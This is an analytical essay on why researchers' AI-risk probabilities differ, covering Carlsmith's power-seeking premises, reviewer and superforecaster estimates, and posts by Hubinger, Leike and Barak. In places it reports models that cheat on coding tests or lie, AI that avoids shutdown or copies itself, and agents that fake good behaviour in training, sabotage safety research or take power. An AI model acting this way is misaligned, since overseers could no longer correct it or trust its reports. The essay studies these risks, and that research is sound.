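In terms of the formula *b* × *d* × *c*, the participants disagreed about *b* for a very capable kind of AI, about something close to *d*, about *c*, and about the effort that influences all three. The concerned participants tended to think that a sufficiently advanced system would very probably develop dangerous goals. The sceptics tended to accept that it might, but saw no compelling reason to think dangerous goals much more likely than other goals. One sceptic put the chance that a sentient AI would seek our extinction at 15%, and suspected that a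 few of the others would find that high. The groups' different rankings of the causes of extinction are therefore not a counterexample to the claim that a person's *d* determines their ranking.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with an answer due by 2030 that would change people's forecasts. The crux that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Across all pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, the median pair started 22.7 percentage points apart and expected the answer to remove about 1.2 points, or 5% of the gap. Much of this expected convergence came from the possibility that the testers find nothing, which would make the concerned group slightly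 less worried. So the participants did not disagree mainly about what AI would be able to do by 2030, at least as far as these questions covered it.

Some answers would drive the groups further apart. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares and Paul Christiano, would say by 2030 that they had halved their own estimates. A concerned participant called Riley, who started at 30%, would drop to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they did not. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their figures either way. Both groups thought the researchers were unlikely to halve their estimates, so the gap would probably widen.

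### Effort

Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% with the most effort and 75% with almost none, and he told Transformer that the risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". Most people give only one figure, which averages the risk across different levels of effort, weighted by how likely they think each level is.

Suppose Karim and Lena both accept Greenblatt's two estimates and, for simplicity, think no other level of effort is possible. Karim puts the chance of high effort at 80%, and Lena at 20%.

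Karim: 0.8 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.21

Lena: 0.2 × 0.07 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.61

Lena's p(doom) is nearly three times Karim's because they disagree about politics, although they agree about what would happen at either level of effort. We can tell this only if they have given their separate estimates, or at least how likely they think a serious effort is. Since *d* depends on the expected effort, Lena's *d* is probably higher too, so the pair would be no use for testing whether *d* determines the ranking.

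Expectations about effort can also change within weeks. Six of the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study lowered their figures during the study. Three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They may not have changed their view of how hard the technical problem is.

### Wording

Two people can also read the same question differently. In May 2021, Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied (*"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, 2021). Both questions asked how likely it is that the future will be worth "drastically less than it could have been" because of a particular cause. The median answer was 20% when the cause was humanity not doing enough technical research on AI safety, and 30% when it was AI systems not doing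 what the people deploying them intended.

The survey is too old to show what its respondents think now. It is also small, and Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, warned that some people's views might have affected whether they replied. But many respondents explained how they had understood the questions, and their comments are good evidence of how much a figure can depend on the question's wording.

The research question asks for a comparison between our future and that of an otherwise similar world that makes a huge effort at technical safety research. Bensinger suggested imagining ten thousand top researchers, running as emulations of human brains, who work on the problem for 200 subjective years before anyone builds artificial general intelligence. The question is easy to mistake for one about how dangerous AI is, but somebody might give a low answer because they think AI will probably go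 well anyway, or because they think it will probably go badly and no amount of technical research would prevent that.

Three respondents all gave 20% to the research question, but they gave 20%, 50% and 90% to the misalignment question, which is closer to alignment. The one who said 50% thought that work on how people deploy AI is really important, and did not count it as technical research. The one who said 90% thought that enough technical research is necessary but not sufficient, because we need a major effort on a far broader range of things. The one who said 20% both times was unsure whether "drastically less" meant a ruined world or a wonderful future that could have been even better, and tried to give an answer between the two. Anyone who saw only the answers to the research question would have concluded that the three agreed.

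Other respondents said what they would have answered on another reading of the same question.

| Question | Answer | On another reading | What the other reading changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 50% | 15% | Takes the question narrowly, leaving out for example futures in which nobody develops sufficiently advanced AI |
| Misalignment | 56% | 38% | Takes the deployers' intentions literally, although these may themselves be bad for the future |
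| Misalignment | 96% | 85% | Leaves out disasters that happen because the deployers did not care |
| Research | 15% | About 30% | Has the researchers build the AI themselves, where the respondent had imagined them handing a blueprint to developers who might ignore it |

Nobody in this table changed their mind about AI. The person who moved from 50% to 15% could have reported the same belief with either number. Two people who answered the same question might therefore differ by 35 points without disagreeing. We can't tell from the survey how common such large shifts are, because respondents chose whether to comment, and Bensinger noticed that those with high figures tended to explain themselves more.

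In another comment, a respondent who gave about 2% to both questions warned that this did not come from doubting that humans would achieve artificial general intelligence, which the respondent thought about 94% likely. The figure can therefore be converted by dividing 2% by 0.94, which gives 2.1%. The low figure reflected optimism about AI itself rather than a low *b*.

A figure's wording can change again when someone else quotes it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) cites the concerned group's 25% as the probability of existential catastrophe in one place and of extinction in another. This hardly matters here, because the only other outcome the study counted was a collapse almost as complete as extinction. The same slip with Bensinger's survey would matter a great deal, because the outcome he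 asked about might include a future full of contented people. Lohn's 25% is also the group's median from the start of the study, which later fell to 20%.

Lohn suggests that imprecise terms may account for some of the disagreement about AI risk, but his main argument is that even a precisely worded probability leaves out how much the person knows. One expert who says 25% might have strong evidence, and be 25% certain that a catastrophe will happen and 75% certain that it won't. Another who says 25% might be 0.1% certain that it will and 0.3% certain that it won't, and know nothing about the remaining 99.6%. Lohn would therefore ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Two researchers who differ in this way but give the same probability do rate the risk equally when asked. Their agreement is fragile, however, because the one who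 knows almost nothing would probably change the figure much more after a single informative experiment.

### When a figure will not convert

The numbers used to convert a person's figure have to come from that person, because the same condition can raise one person's estimate and lower another's. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year up to 2070. A participant called Vincent gave a 60% chance of existential catastrophe with such growth and about 14% without it, reasoning that AI able to transform the economy has a lot in common with AI able to end the world. Another, Stella, gave 1% with the growth and about 20% without it. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so Stella took the growth as a sign that people had learned to control very capable systems. Of the 22 participants, ten thought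 the growth would mean a higher risk, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no difference.

When we don't have the person's own numbers for converting a figure, we may still be able to set a limit on what the converted figure could be. Nobody can consistently give extinction a higher probability than extinction or collapse together, or give a higher figure for doom by 2050 than by 2100. Adding misuse to a figure for misalignment can't lower it. If safety work helps at all, a figure that assumes little of it should be at least as high as one that assumes a lot. These rules are sometimes enough to show a disagreement. The concerned group's median for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' median for all the broader harms by the same year was 7.6%, so the concerned group's total for those harms had to be higher than the sceptics'.

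Limits are less helpful for the figures people usually quote. Transformer reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. The table lists this estimate with some of the figures above.

| Figure | Outcome | Causes | Time frame | Effort | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
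| Dalrymple, 5% to 8% | Extinction | AI | Not reported | No further progress on alignment | January 2026 |
| Greenblatt, 7% | Takeover | Misalignment | Not reported | Political will for international coordination, and large investment in safety | 2025 |
| Concerned group's median, 20% | Extinction or permanent collapse | AI | By 2100 | Whatever each participant expected | May 2023 |
| Median answer to Bensinger's misalignment question, 30% | A future worth drastically less than it could have been | AI that does not do what its deployers intended | None | Whatever each respondent expected | May 2021 |

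No two rows match. Amodei's 25% is close to the concerned group's 20%, but with so many blanks we can't say whether he agrees with them. He could mean extinction or a dictatorship, within ten years or at any time.

Dalrymple's 5% to 8% assumes no further progress on alignment, so it should be no higher once it accounts for the progress he expects. Counting only outcomes before 2100 could lower it but not raise it. Including permanent collapse could raise it, but probably not by much, because few disasters would keep the human population below a million for a million years without causing extinction. Dalrymple in January 2026 was therefore very probably less worried than the median participant in the concerned group in May 2023.

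That still doesn't tell us whether he disagrees with those participants today, and we can't calculate what a 2023 figure would be now. Some of them may since have changed their minds as much as Dalrymple did. Even someone who works in the field can be wrong about how its views have changed. In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would give more than 10% to a claim much like his research question. When he ran the survey four years later, 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations (58%) did so. He thought that opinion had probably shifted, but also that his prediction might have been wrong when he made it. If one of two figures is several years old, we should look for a newer statement by the same person. If there isn't one, we can conclude only that the two people agreed or disagreed at the time.

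## Comparing the estimates behind each total

Few researchers have published the separate estimates behind their totals in the same form. The best collection comes from the reviewers of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, most of whom gave probabilities for the same steps of his argument.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and hacking. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would affect those plans. His argument that they could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 has six premises.

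| Premise | What it claims | Carlsmith's estimate, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive | 40% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
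| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Each estimate assumes that the premises above it are true, so Carlsmith can multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.05

Carlsmith thinks there is a 40% chance that systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are "much harder" to build than systems that would, "but which are at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway". This estimate of alignment difficulty is different from his *d*, the chance that powerful AI ends up misaligned. The premise could be true while *d* is low, if every developer does the extra work, or false while *d* is high, if developers in a race skip even an easy procedure.

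We get closer to *d* by multiplying the estimates for alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. For Carlsmith, this gives 0.40 × 0.65, or 26%. This is the chance, once people can build APS systems and have strong reasons to, that alignment is comparatively hard and that deployed systems do enormous damage by seeking power. Systems that do this are misaligned, so if we assume that somebody builds APS systems in these circumstances, Carlsmith's *d* should be at least about 26%. It could be a good deal higher, because a misaligned system may do less than a trillion dollars of damage, and because developers may fail to align a system that would have been easy to align.

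### The reviewers

Carlsmith published the reviews, with a table of the estimates, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Most were public by October 2022, when he added forecaster Eli Lifland's. He added philosopher Ben Levinstein's review in July 2023. The first of the two anonymous reviewers is a software engineer on an AI research team, and the second is an academic computer scientist. All the figures are for 2070.

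| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
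| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | No answer | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | Over 99% | 50% | No answer | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

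Carlsmith and Leopold Aschenbrenner both give 40% for alignment difficulty, but Carlsmith's total is ten times as high. When both totals are products, the ratio between them is the product of the ratios between the individual premises. These two agree exactly about incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, so those ratios are all 1, and the other three premises account for the whole gap:

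- Timelines: 65% / 25% = 2.6
- Disempowerment: 40% / 20% = 2
- Catastrophe: 95% / 50% = 1.9

Multiplying these gives 9.9. Aschenbrenner's estimate of alignment difficulty doesn't support inferring from the totals that he thought alignment much easier, and neither does the floor for *d*, which is 26% for both men.

Aschenbrenner put only 50% on the catastrophe premise, partly because he thought the values of uncorrected AI systems would probably be only subtly misaligned and might even be better than human values. This is a belief about how alignment will turn out, but it enters the calculation through his estimate of whether losing power would be a catastrophe. So although he and Carlsmith agree about how likely a serious alignment failure is, they may disagree about how bad the resulting systems' goals would be. The numbers alone don't show this, so it helps to read the reasons given for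 every premise, including those whose names don't mention alignment.

The philosopher David Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both reach a total of 2%, but Wallace puts alignment difficulty at 30% and the reviewer puts it at 80%. Their estimates for timelines also differ by a factor of nine. The premise about high-impact failures, which Wallace puts at 95% and the reviewer at 10%, brings their totals together. It also makes the floor for *d* higher for Wallace (28.5%) than for the reviewer (8%), despite Wallace's lower estimate for alignment difficulty.

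We still can't say which of them has the higher *d*. The anonymous reviewer expected small failures to act as warnings that would prevent large ones. The reviewer's *d* could be far above 8% if this means that many systems would be misaligned but people would catch them early, or close to 8% if it means that people would learn to align later systems. The reviewer also thought AI might need better control over its decisions before it could become more capable, which is a reason to expect less misalignment.

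The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland are a better match. Both give 75% for alignment difficulty and 90% for each of the premises just before and after it, and the floor for *d* is 67.5% for both. Yet Kokotajlo's total is 65% and Lifland's is 30%. Kokotajlo is somewhat more pessimistic about timelines, disempowerment and catastrophe, but these differences make his product only about 1.45 times Lifland's. The rest of the gap comes from how he arrived at his total.

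Any of these pairs could also agree less closely than it appears from the numbers. *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked reviewers for rough probabilities of "imprecisely operationalized claims", and Carlsmith warns that people who disagree about a premise may not have the same thing in mind. The same may be true of people who agree, since nobody specified, for instance, how much extra work would make an aligned system "much harder" to build.

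### When the conditions differ

Nate Soares, who also reviewed the report, gives 95% for a premise similar to alignment difficulty in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). His estimate is conditional only on APS systems being feasible, while Carlsmith's 40% is also conditional on strong incentives to build them. The two researchers' estimates can still be compared because Carlsmith's appendix contains a shorter version of the argument with the same condition Soares used.

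| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Alignment is comparatively difficult, given that they are feasible | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Deployed misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe, given both of the above | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| Total | 5% | 77% | 17 |

Soares and Carlsmith's estimates of alignment difficulty differ by a factor of 2.7, but they disagree more about what happens afterwards. Soares thought few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so warnings of that size would be rare. He also thought people would squander any warnings they got, and pointed to the response to the coronavirus. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but he expected that an AI crashing the financial system and killing 50 million people would lead to bans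 on research and intense international coordination.

Even the factor of 2.7 depends partly on how people are expected to behave. Soares thought the premise was very likely true because developers would feel forced to deploy systems that did not even look especially safe. Here too, he did not expect the technical problem to be extraordinarily hard. In one of his scenarios, a developer finds a system drawing up plans to kill everyone, retrains it until the plans no longer appear, and deploys it. Carlsmith replied that the head of a laboratory who saw such plans would react much more strongly. The premise depends on which misaligned systems are attractive enough to deploy, so two people with the same technical view can give it different probabilities if one trusts developers more.

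Soares's 95% is hard to compare with anyone else's estimate for two further reasons. He answered for his own idea of a dangerous AI, which he thought might not quite fit Carlsmith's definition. He also said that humanity's odds would be much better if artificial general intelligence arrived after 2070, so his figure does not apply to AI that arrives later.

### The superforecasters

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters to assess Carlsmith's premises. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, funded the project. The superforecasters first forecast separately, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, and made their final changes in May 2023.

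| Premise | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Total | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first three premises, including alignment difficulty, but their total was only a fifth of his. Their low probability of disempowerment alone lowers the product by a factor of eight. Someone who used p(doom) to measure alignment difficulty would have wrongly concluded that Carlsmith thought alignment was harder than the superforecasters did.

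The superforecasters probably do not have a higher *d* than Carlsmith either. Multiplying their medians for alignment difficulty and high-impact failures gives 14.5%, compared with his 26%. This figure is approximate, because a group's medians need not multiply as one person's estimates do, and like the other floors it leaves out misaligned systems that do less damage. Even so, the 58% is not enough to support a claim that they agree with Carlsmith about alignment or are more pessimistic about it.

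The individual forecasts differ even more widely. One superforecaster with expertise in AI gave 37.5% for alignment difficulty, almost the same as Carlsmith, but a total of 0.000009%, more than 500,000 times smaller than his. This person put 0.1% on disempowerment and 0.1% on it being a catastrophe if it happened. Another gave separate forecasts for two definitions of strategic awareness, so even one person's estimates can depend on which systems the question covers.

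The superforecasters also answered a question with a later deadline. They gave a 6% chance that, if artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, humanity will by 2200 have gone extinct or had its potential drastically curtailed through losing control of it. Dividing their 1% total for 2070 by their 80% for timelines gives only 1.25%. The two figures concern different systems and somewhat different outcomes, but the extra 130 years may explain part of the gap. Their low total for 2070 is therefore weak evidence that they expected powerful AI to remain safe.

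### Does multiplying make the totals too low?

Soares thought Carlsmith's method was biased. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will tend to give every premise a probability near 50%. With three premises this produces a total of about 12.5%, and with six about 1.6%, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the number of premises.

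The objection has a second part, which concerns the conditions. If one underlying fact makes several premises true together, learning that the early ones are true should make us much more confident of the later ones. People tend to underestimate how much. In an invented example, Mona thinks there is an even chance that AI developers will turn out to be careless. If they are careless, each of three premises has a 90% chance of being true, and if they are careful, each has a 10% chance. Considered alone, every premise has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The correct answer is nearly three times as high:

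0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.365

Mona could have reached a total of about 36% by multiplying 50% for the first premise, 82% for the second given the first, and 89% for the third given both. Her mistake would have been to leave the second and third estimates at 50%.

There is some evidence that people make this mistake. Soares got 77% from three premises, then 69% when he quickly put his own numbers on all six. Kokotajlo's six estimates multiply to about 44%, but he stated a total of 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the total they gave directly. This evidence is not conclusive. Soares and Kokotajlo both already believed in the bias, and Kokotajlo also thought that the views of pessimists deserved some weight. A group's median total can also differ from the product of its medians without anyone making a mistake. Reviewers whose totals match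 their products, such as Lifland and Garfinkel, don't help either, because they may simply have multiplied, in which case we don't know what total they would have given if asked for one directly.

Carlsmith replied that some events really do require many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Reducing an argument to one or two premises, he said, can hide how much it requires. He also doubted that all of his premises were closely connected, since how easy alignment is seems to have little to do with how soon AI arrives or how well society responds. But he conceded that high-impact failures and disempowerment might be more closely linked than his estimates allowed. He also noted that his three-premise version gave about 5%, the same as the six-premise version. This is weaker support than it seems, because he had deliberately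 made his numbers consistent across the versions and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

Soares also pointed out that survival can be the outcome that needs many things to go right. We might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture competent at alignment. If we give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that we don't need all three, since a fairly incompetent field might still solve an easy problem. This seems right, but it also applies to his own argument, since a catastrophe can happen without all six premises being true. He allowed a percentage point or two for such cases, while Soares thought they deserved more.

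The bias matters most to a comparison when it affects two people differently. If both underestimate the later premises by the same factor, the ratio between their totals does not change. But Kokotajlo corrected for the bias and Lifland, judging by his total, apparently did not. The correction raised Kokotajlo's total by a factor of about 1.5, which accounts for as much of the gap between their totals as all their differences on the premises combined. We should therefore compare totals only when both are products of the premise estimates or both are direct estimates. The individual estimates of alignment difficulty are safer to compare than the totals, because adjusting a total does not change them.

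### When only the total changes

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to his report to say that his total had risen to more than 10%. He didn't say in the note which premises he had changed his mind about, so his 40% for alignment difficulty remains an estimate from April 2021.

If he had become certain of both timelines and incentives and changed nothing else, his product would be 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9%, which is still below his new total. So he must have raised at least one of the four later estimates, or his allowance for catastrophes outside the argument. But he need not have changed his mind about alignment difficulty. Raising disempowerment from 40% to 80% would be enough, and he had told Soares he might revise that estimate. It would therefore be a mistake to double his 40% for alignment difficulty just because his total doubled.

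He published the superforecasters' results in October 2023 and wrote that they had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view but had not changed it very much. The other reviewers may also have changed their minds since they filled in the form. Their estimates are useful for learning how such comparisons work, but anyone comparing two reviewers' current views needs newer figures.

### Sorting reasons for optimism

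Most researchers have never put numbers on Carlsmith's premises, but many have said why they expect humanity to survive. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne divide such reasons into four kinds. The table matches each kind to the factor it would lower in *b* × *d* × *c*, where *b* is the chance that somebody builds powerful AI and *c* is the chance of catastrophe if it is misaligned.

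| Survival story | Why AI does not destroy humanity | Factor it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful | *b* |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful | *b* |
| Alignment | The AI's goals do not lead it to destroy us | *d* |
| Oversight | We can reliably detect and disable systems that want to | *c* |

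Only the alignment story is a belief about alignment. Garfinkel and Wallace both give versions of it. Garfinkel comments that it may be easy in practice to select for AI that doesn't seek power, and Wallace suspects that people will need to understand an AI's goals before they can build APS systems at all. Aschenbrenner gives an oversight story, expecting that cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AI would make correction easy. Warnings from small accidents could support any story except a technical plateau, depending on whether people respond with a ban, better training or closer monitoring.

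People often give longer timelines as a reason for optimism too, but a longer timeline is not a survival story in this sense. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, so a delay until 2100 only postpones the question of whether humanity survives.

"AI Survival Stories" calculates p(doom) from four stories about how humanity might survive AI. It estimates the probability of each story assuming the earlier ones have failed, then multiplies the chances of failure. For example, an invented "alignment fan" gives 10% to a technical plateau, 20% to a cultural plateau, 50% to alignment and 40% to oversight, so their p(doom) is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Suppose a second person swaps two of these numbers, giving 50% to a cultural plateau and 20% to alignment. This person's p(doom) is also 21.6%, but they disagree substantially with the first about alignment, putting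 its chance of failure at 80% instead of 50%.

They would probably also rank misuse differently. A ban that stops anyone from building extremely powerful AI protects us both from the systems themselves and from terrorists who would use them, whereas aligned AI might obey a terrorist. Cappelen and colleagues explicitly count a technical plateau as protection against both. Expecting either plateau therefore lowers a researcher's estimate of both risks, while expecting alignment lowers only the estimate of the risk from the systems themselves.

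The objection about multiplying applies to this method too. Cappelen and colleagues argue that fairly conservative estimates still imply a significant risk, since someone who gives each of the four stories a 50% chance gets a p(doom) of 6.25%. But any four-step argument gives 6.25% if each step has a 50% chance. The taxonomy is more useful for sorting reasons than for calculating a total.

Even the alignment story does not require alignment as we have defined it. An AI that ignored its developers and left Earth to study mathematics would be misaligned, but it would fit the alignment story because its goals did not lead it to harm us. Someone who expects AI to be indifferent in this way could think the alignment story is very likely and still have a high *d*.

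Other reasons for differing are too vague to classify. Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he differed from Carlsmith's 5% mainly because he was more optimistic about possible remedies, and that the difference was tiny compared with their overall uncertainty. A remedy could be a better way to train AI, a better way to catch it misbehaving, or a law. We would have to find out which he meant before treating his optimism as a belief about alignment.

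Some reasons do not fit the taxonomy. The philosopher Christian Tarsney thought it plausible that, in the scenarios where AI takes power from us, we should have given it that power ourselves. A similar judgement may partly explain why the superforecasters gave the catastrophe premise 40% while Carlsmith gave it 95%. Carlsmith regarded that premise as substantially a matter of philosophy rather than forecasting. Someone who held Tarsney's view could be certain that misaligned AI will take over and still give a low p(doom).

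## Interpreting statements made in words

Many researchers have written thousands of words about alignment without giving a probability that we could use. Their writing has an advantage over a bare number, since it usually includes their reasons. But a sentence like "alignment is hard" fits a wide range of beliefs. Before comparing it with anybody else's sentence, we should turn it into a more definite claim by asking five questions, two of which (about the system and the effort) are already on the form for *d*:

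- Which system does the speaker have in mind?
- By when does the speaker expect that system, or a solution?
- How much effort does the speaker assume people will make?
- What is the speaker comparing alignment with when calling it hard?
- What does the speaker expect to observe if the claim is true, and what if it is false?

In an invented example, Nils tells an audience that alignment is hard. The rest of his talk makes clear that he means aligning AI that outperforms its developers at everything. He expects such AI by 2035 and assumes companies will spend about as much on safety as they do now. He compares the problem with making airliners safe, and he expects some models to pass every safety test and then misbehave in use. Olga also says alignment is hard, but she means that nobody can yet build a chatbot that a determined user cannot trick. Nils might agree with her about chatbots and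 still think her problem has little to do with his.

The question about observations is often the most revealing. If Nils and Olga would bet on different results from the same experiment, they probably don't hold the same belief, even if they use similar words.

### Two posts from Anthropic

Evan Hubinger posted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* on 27 November 2025. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, posted *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", in January 2026. From the titles alone, Hubinger might seem a pessimist and Leike an optimist. The table lists their answers to the five questions where the posts give them.

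| Question | Hubinger | Leike |
|---|---|---|
| System | AI smarter than the people overseeing it | An AI as good as people at alignment research, and separately superintelligence |
| By when | No date | No date, but the AI researcher is "in sight" |
| Effort | Not specified, though he lists the research he thinks we need | Not specified, though he says the work must continue |
| Compared with what | The Apollo programme, on Olah's graph | The misbehaviour of models in early 2025, which had made him nervous |
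| Expected observations | Models that hide their misalignment better, and power-seeking after training on long tasks | Models that gradually take over alignment research, while developers adapt their safeguards |

They agree about a good deal:

- Current models are fairly well aligned.
- The problem has been easy so far, because people can still read what a model does and check it.
- Nobody has solved the problem of overseeing an AI whose work people cannot understand.
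- AI should do much of the alignment research, and people should keep working on it in the meantime.
- AI may advance too fast to leave enough time for that research.

Leike even writes that aligning superintelligence "might end up being extremely difficult", which could have come from Hubinger's post.

Their main disagreement is about how much to conclude from the progress of 2025. Leike recalls that the first models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, behaved worryingly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. He had feared that more of this training would make models use deception to pursue their own goals. But Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025 on the company's best measure of alignment, an automated audit in which one AI tries to provoke the model into misbehaving and another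 judges the result. Simple changes to the training data almost eliminated one serious problem, models harming people while acting on their own. Leike concludes that developers can manage misalignment while they increase reinforcement learning.

Hubinger doesn't dispute those results, but he thinks developers have barely begun the most dangerous kind of training, which uses tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company. Such tasks reward a model for gathering resources and power, so they could produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. That agent would behave well during training to stop developers from changing those goals. If Hubinger is right, the fixes of 2025 may stop working as this kind of training grows, while similar fixes should mostly keep working if Leike is right. But Leike concedes that the increase in reinforcement learning is "by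 no means finished", so he may be only somewhat more confident than Hubinger.

They also differ about whether an automated researcher lets us avoid the hardest part of the problem. Leike still thinks, as he did when Martin cited him, that we only have to align a model that can do alignment research for us. In his view, it must be as good at the work as we are, and we must trust it more than we trust ourselves. He thinks people will be able to read its work, because alignment research is their own field, and that if humans could find a way to align superintelligence, so could the model. Hubinger calls this "a very good plan" but thinks aligning the model might require solving some of the hard problems first. He adds that the research may still need a lot of human labour when those problems arrive, and that people who have never worked on them won't know what to ask the model for. There might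 also be too little time for the model to finish.

Leike admits, as a weakness in the plan, that his team made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no reliable measure of success and include alignment research. He hopes to get around this by making much of the research measurable. In a later experiment, Anthropic had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce common alignment failures, such as deception and flattery. The best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. This is encouraging for Leike's plan where success is measurable, but it is weaker evidence against Hubinger's doubts, which concern systems whose behaviour nobody can reliably score.

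Each post also covers topics the other omits. Hubinger, replying to a comment, worries that a misaligned model might sabotage safety research and align its successor to itself. Leike describes how much research Claude already does, including writing almost all of his team's research code. He also remarks that it would be pretty easy to make an "evil version of Claude", which is a point about misuse. But he doesn't compare the danger of misuse with that of misalignment, and Hubinger doesn't discuss misuse.

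Only Hubinger gives probabilities. In early 2024 he estimated the chance that each of three processes would cause catastrophic misalignment:

- 5% to 10% for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text
- 10% to 15% for reinforcement learning that accidentally favours a misaligned persona, one of the characters a model can play
- 20% to 25% for reinforcement learning on long tasks

By November 2025 he had lowered the estimate for pretraining to between 1% and 5%. He gave no new figures for the other two processes. If those have not changed, the chance that at least one of the three is catastrophic is between 20% and 45%. The lower limit uses his low estimates and assumes that the less likely problems occur only when the likeliest one does, while the upper limit uses his high estimates and assumes that no two occur together. This range is not his *d*, because a model could be misaligned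 without causing a catastrophe, and the three processes do not include failures to oversee a system smarter than we are.

The titles make the two men seem to disagree more than they do. Both describe alignment as unsolved, and a problem can be hard and solvable, as the Apollo Moon landing was. "Solvable" in Leike's subtitle is also easy to misread as a forecast that developers will succeed, but he warns that they might not. The titles leave out what the two men do disagree about, which is whether the good behaviour of today's models is much evidence of how more capable ones will behave. Leike's *d* is probably lower, but he gives no number, so we can't say by how much. The posts are not enough to show that the two men agree.

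### Barak and his critics

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, took a third position in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* on 30 March 2026. The graphs are fake because he drew them from intuition. He agrees with Leike that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but thinks alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes. Models are still dishonest at times, find loopholes in their tasks, and give in to deliberate manipulation. Developers also have to learn to align huge numbers of agents working together.

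Barak rejects the idea that alignment is already good enough for AI to take over alignment research. Leike makes the weaker claim that a suitable AI is in sight, so the two statements are compatible, though Barak's could be read as a reply. Both expect AI to help with alignment research and people to keep working on it. They differ in emphasis, as Barak stresses that we can't wait for AI to solve the problem because companies will be giving it increasingly important work in the meantime.

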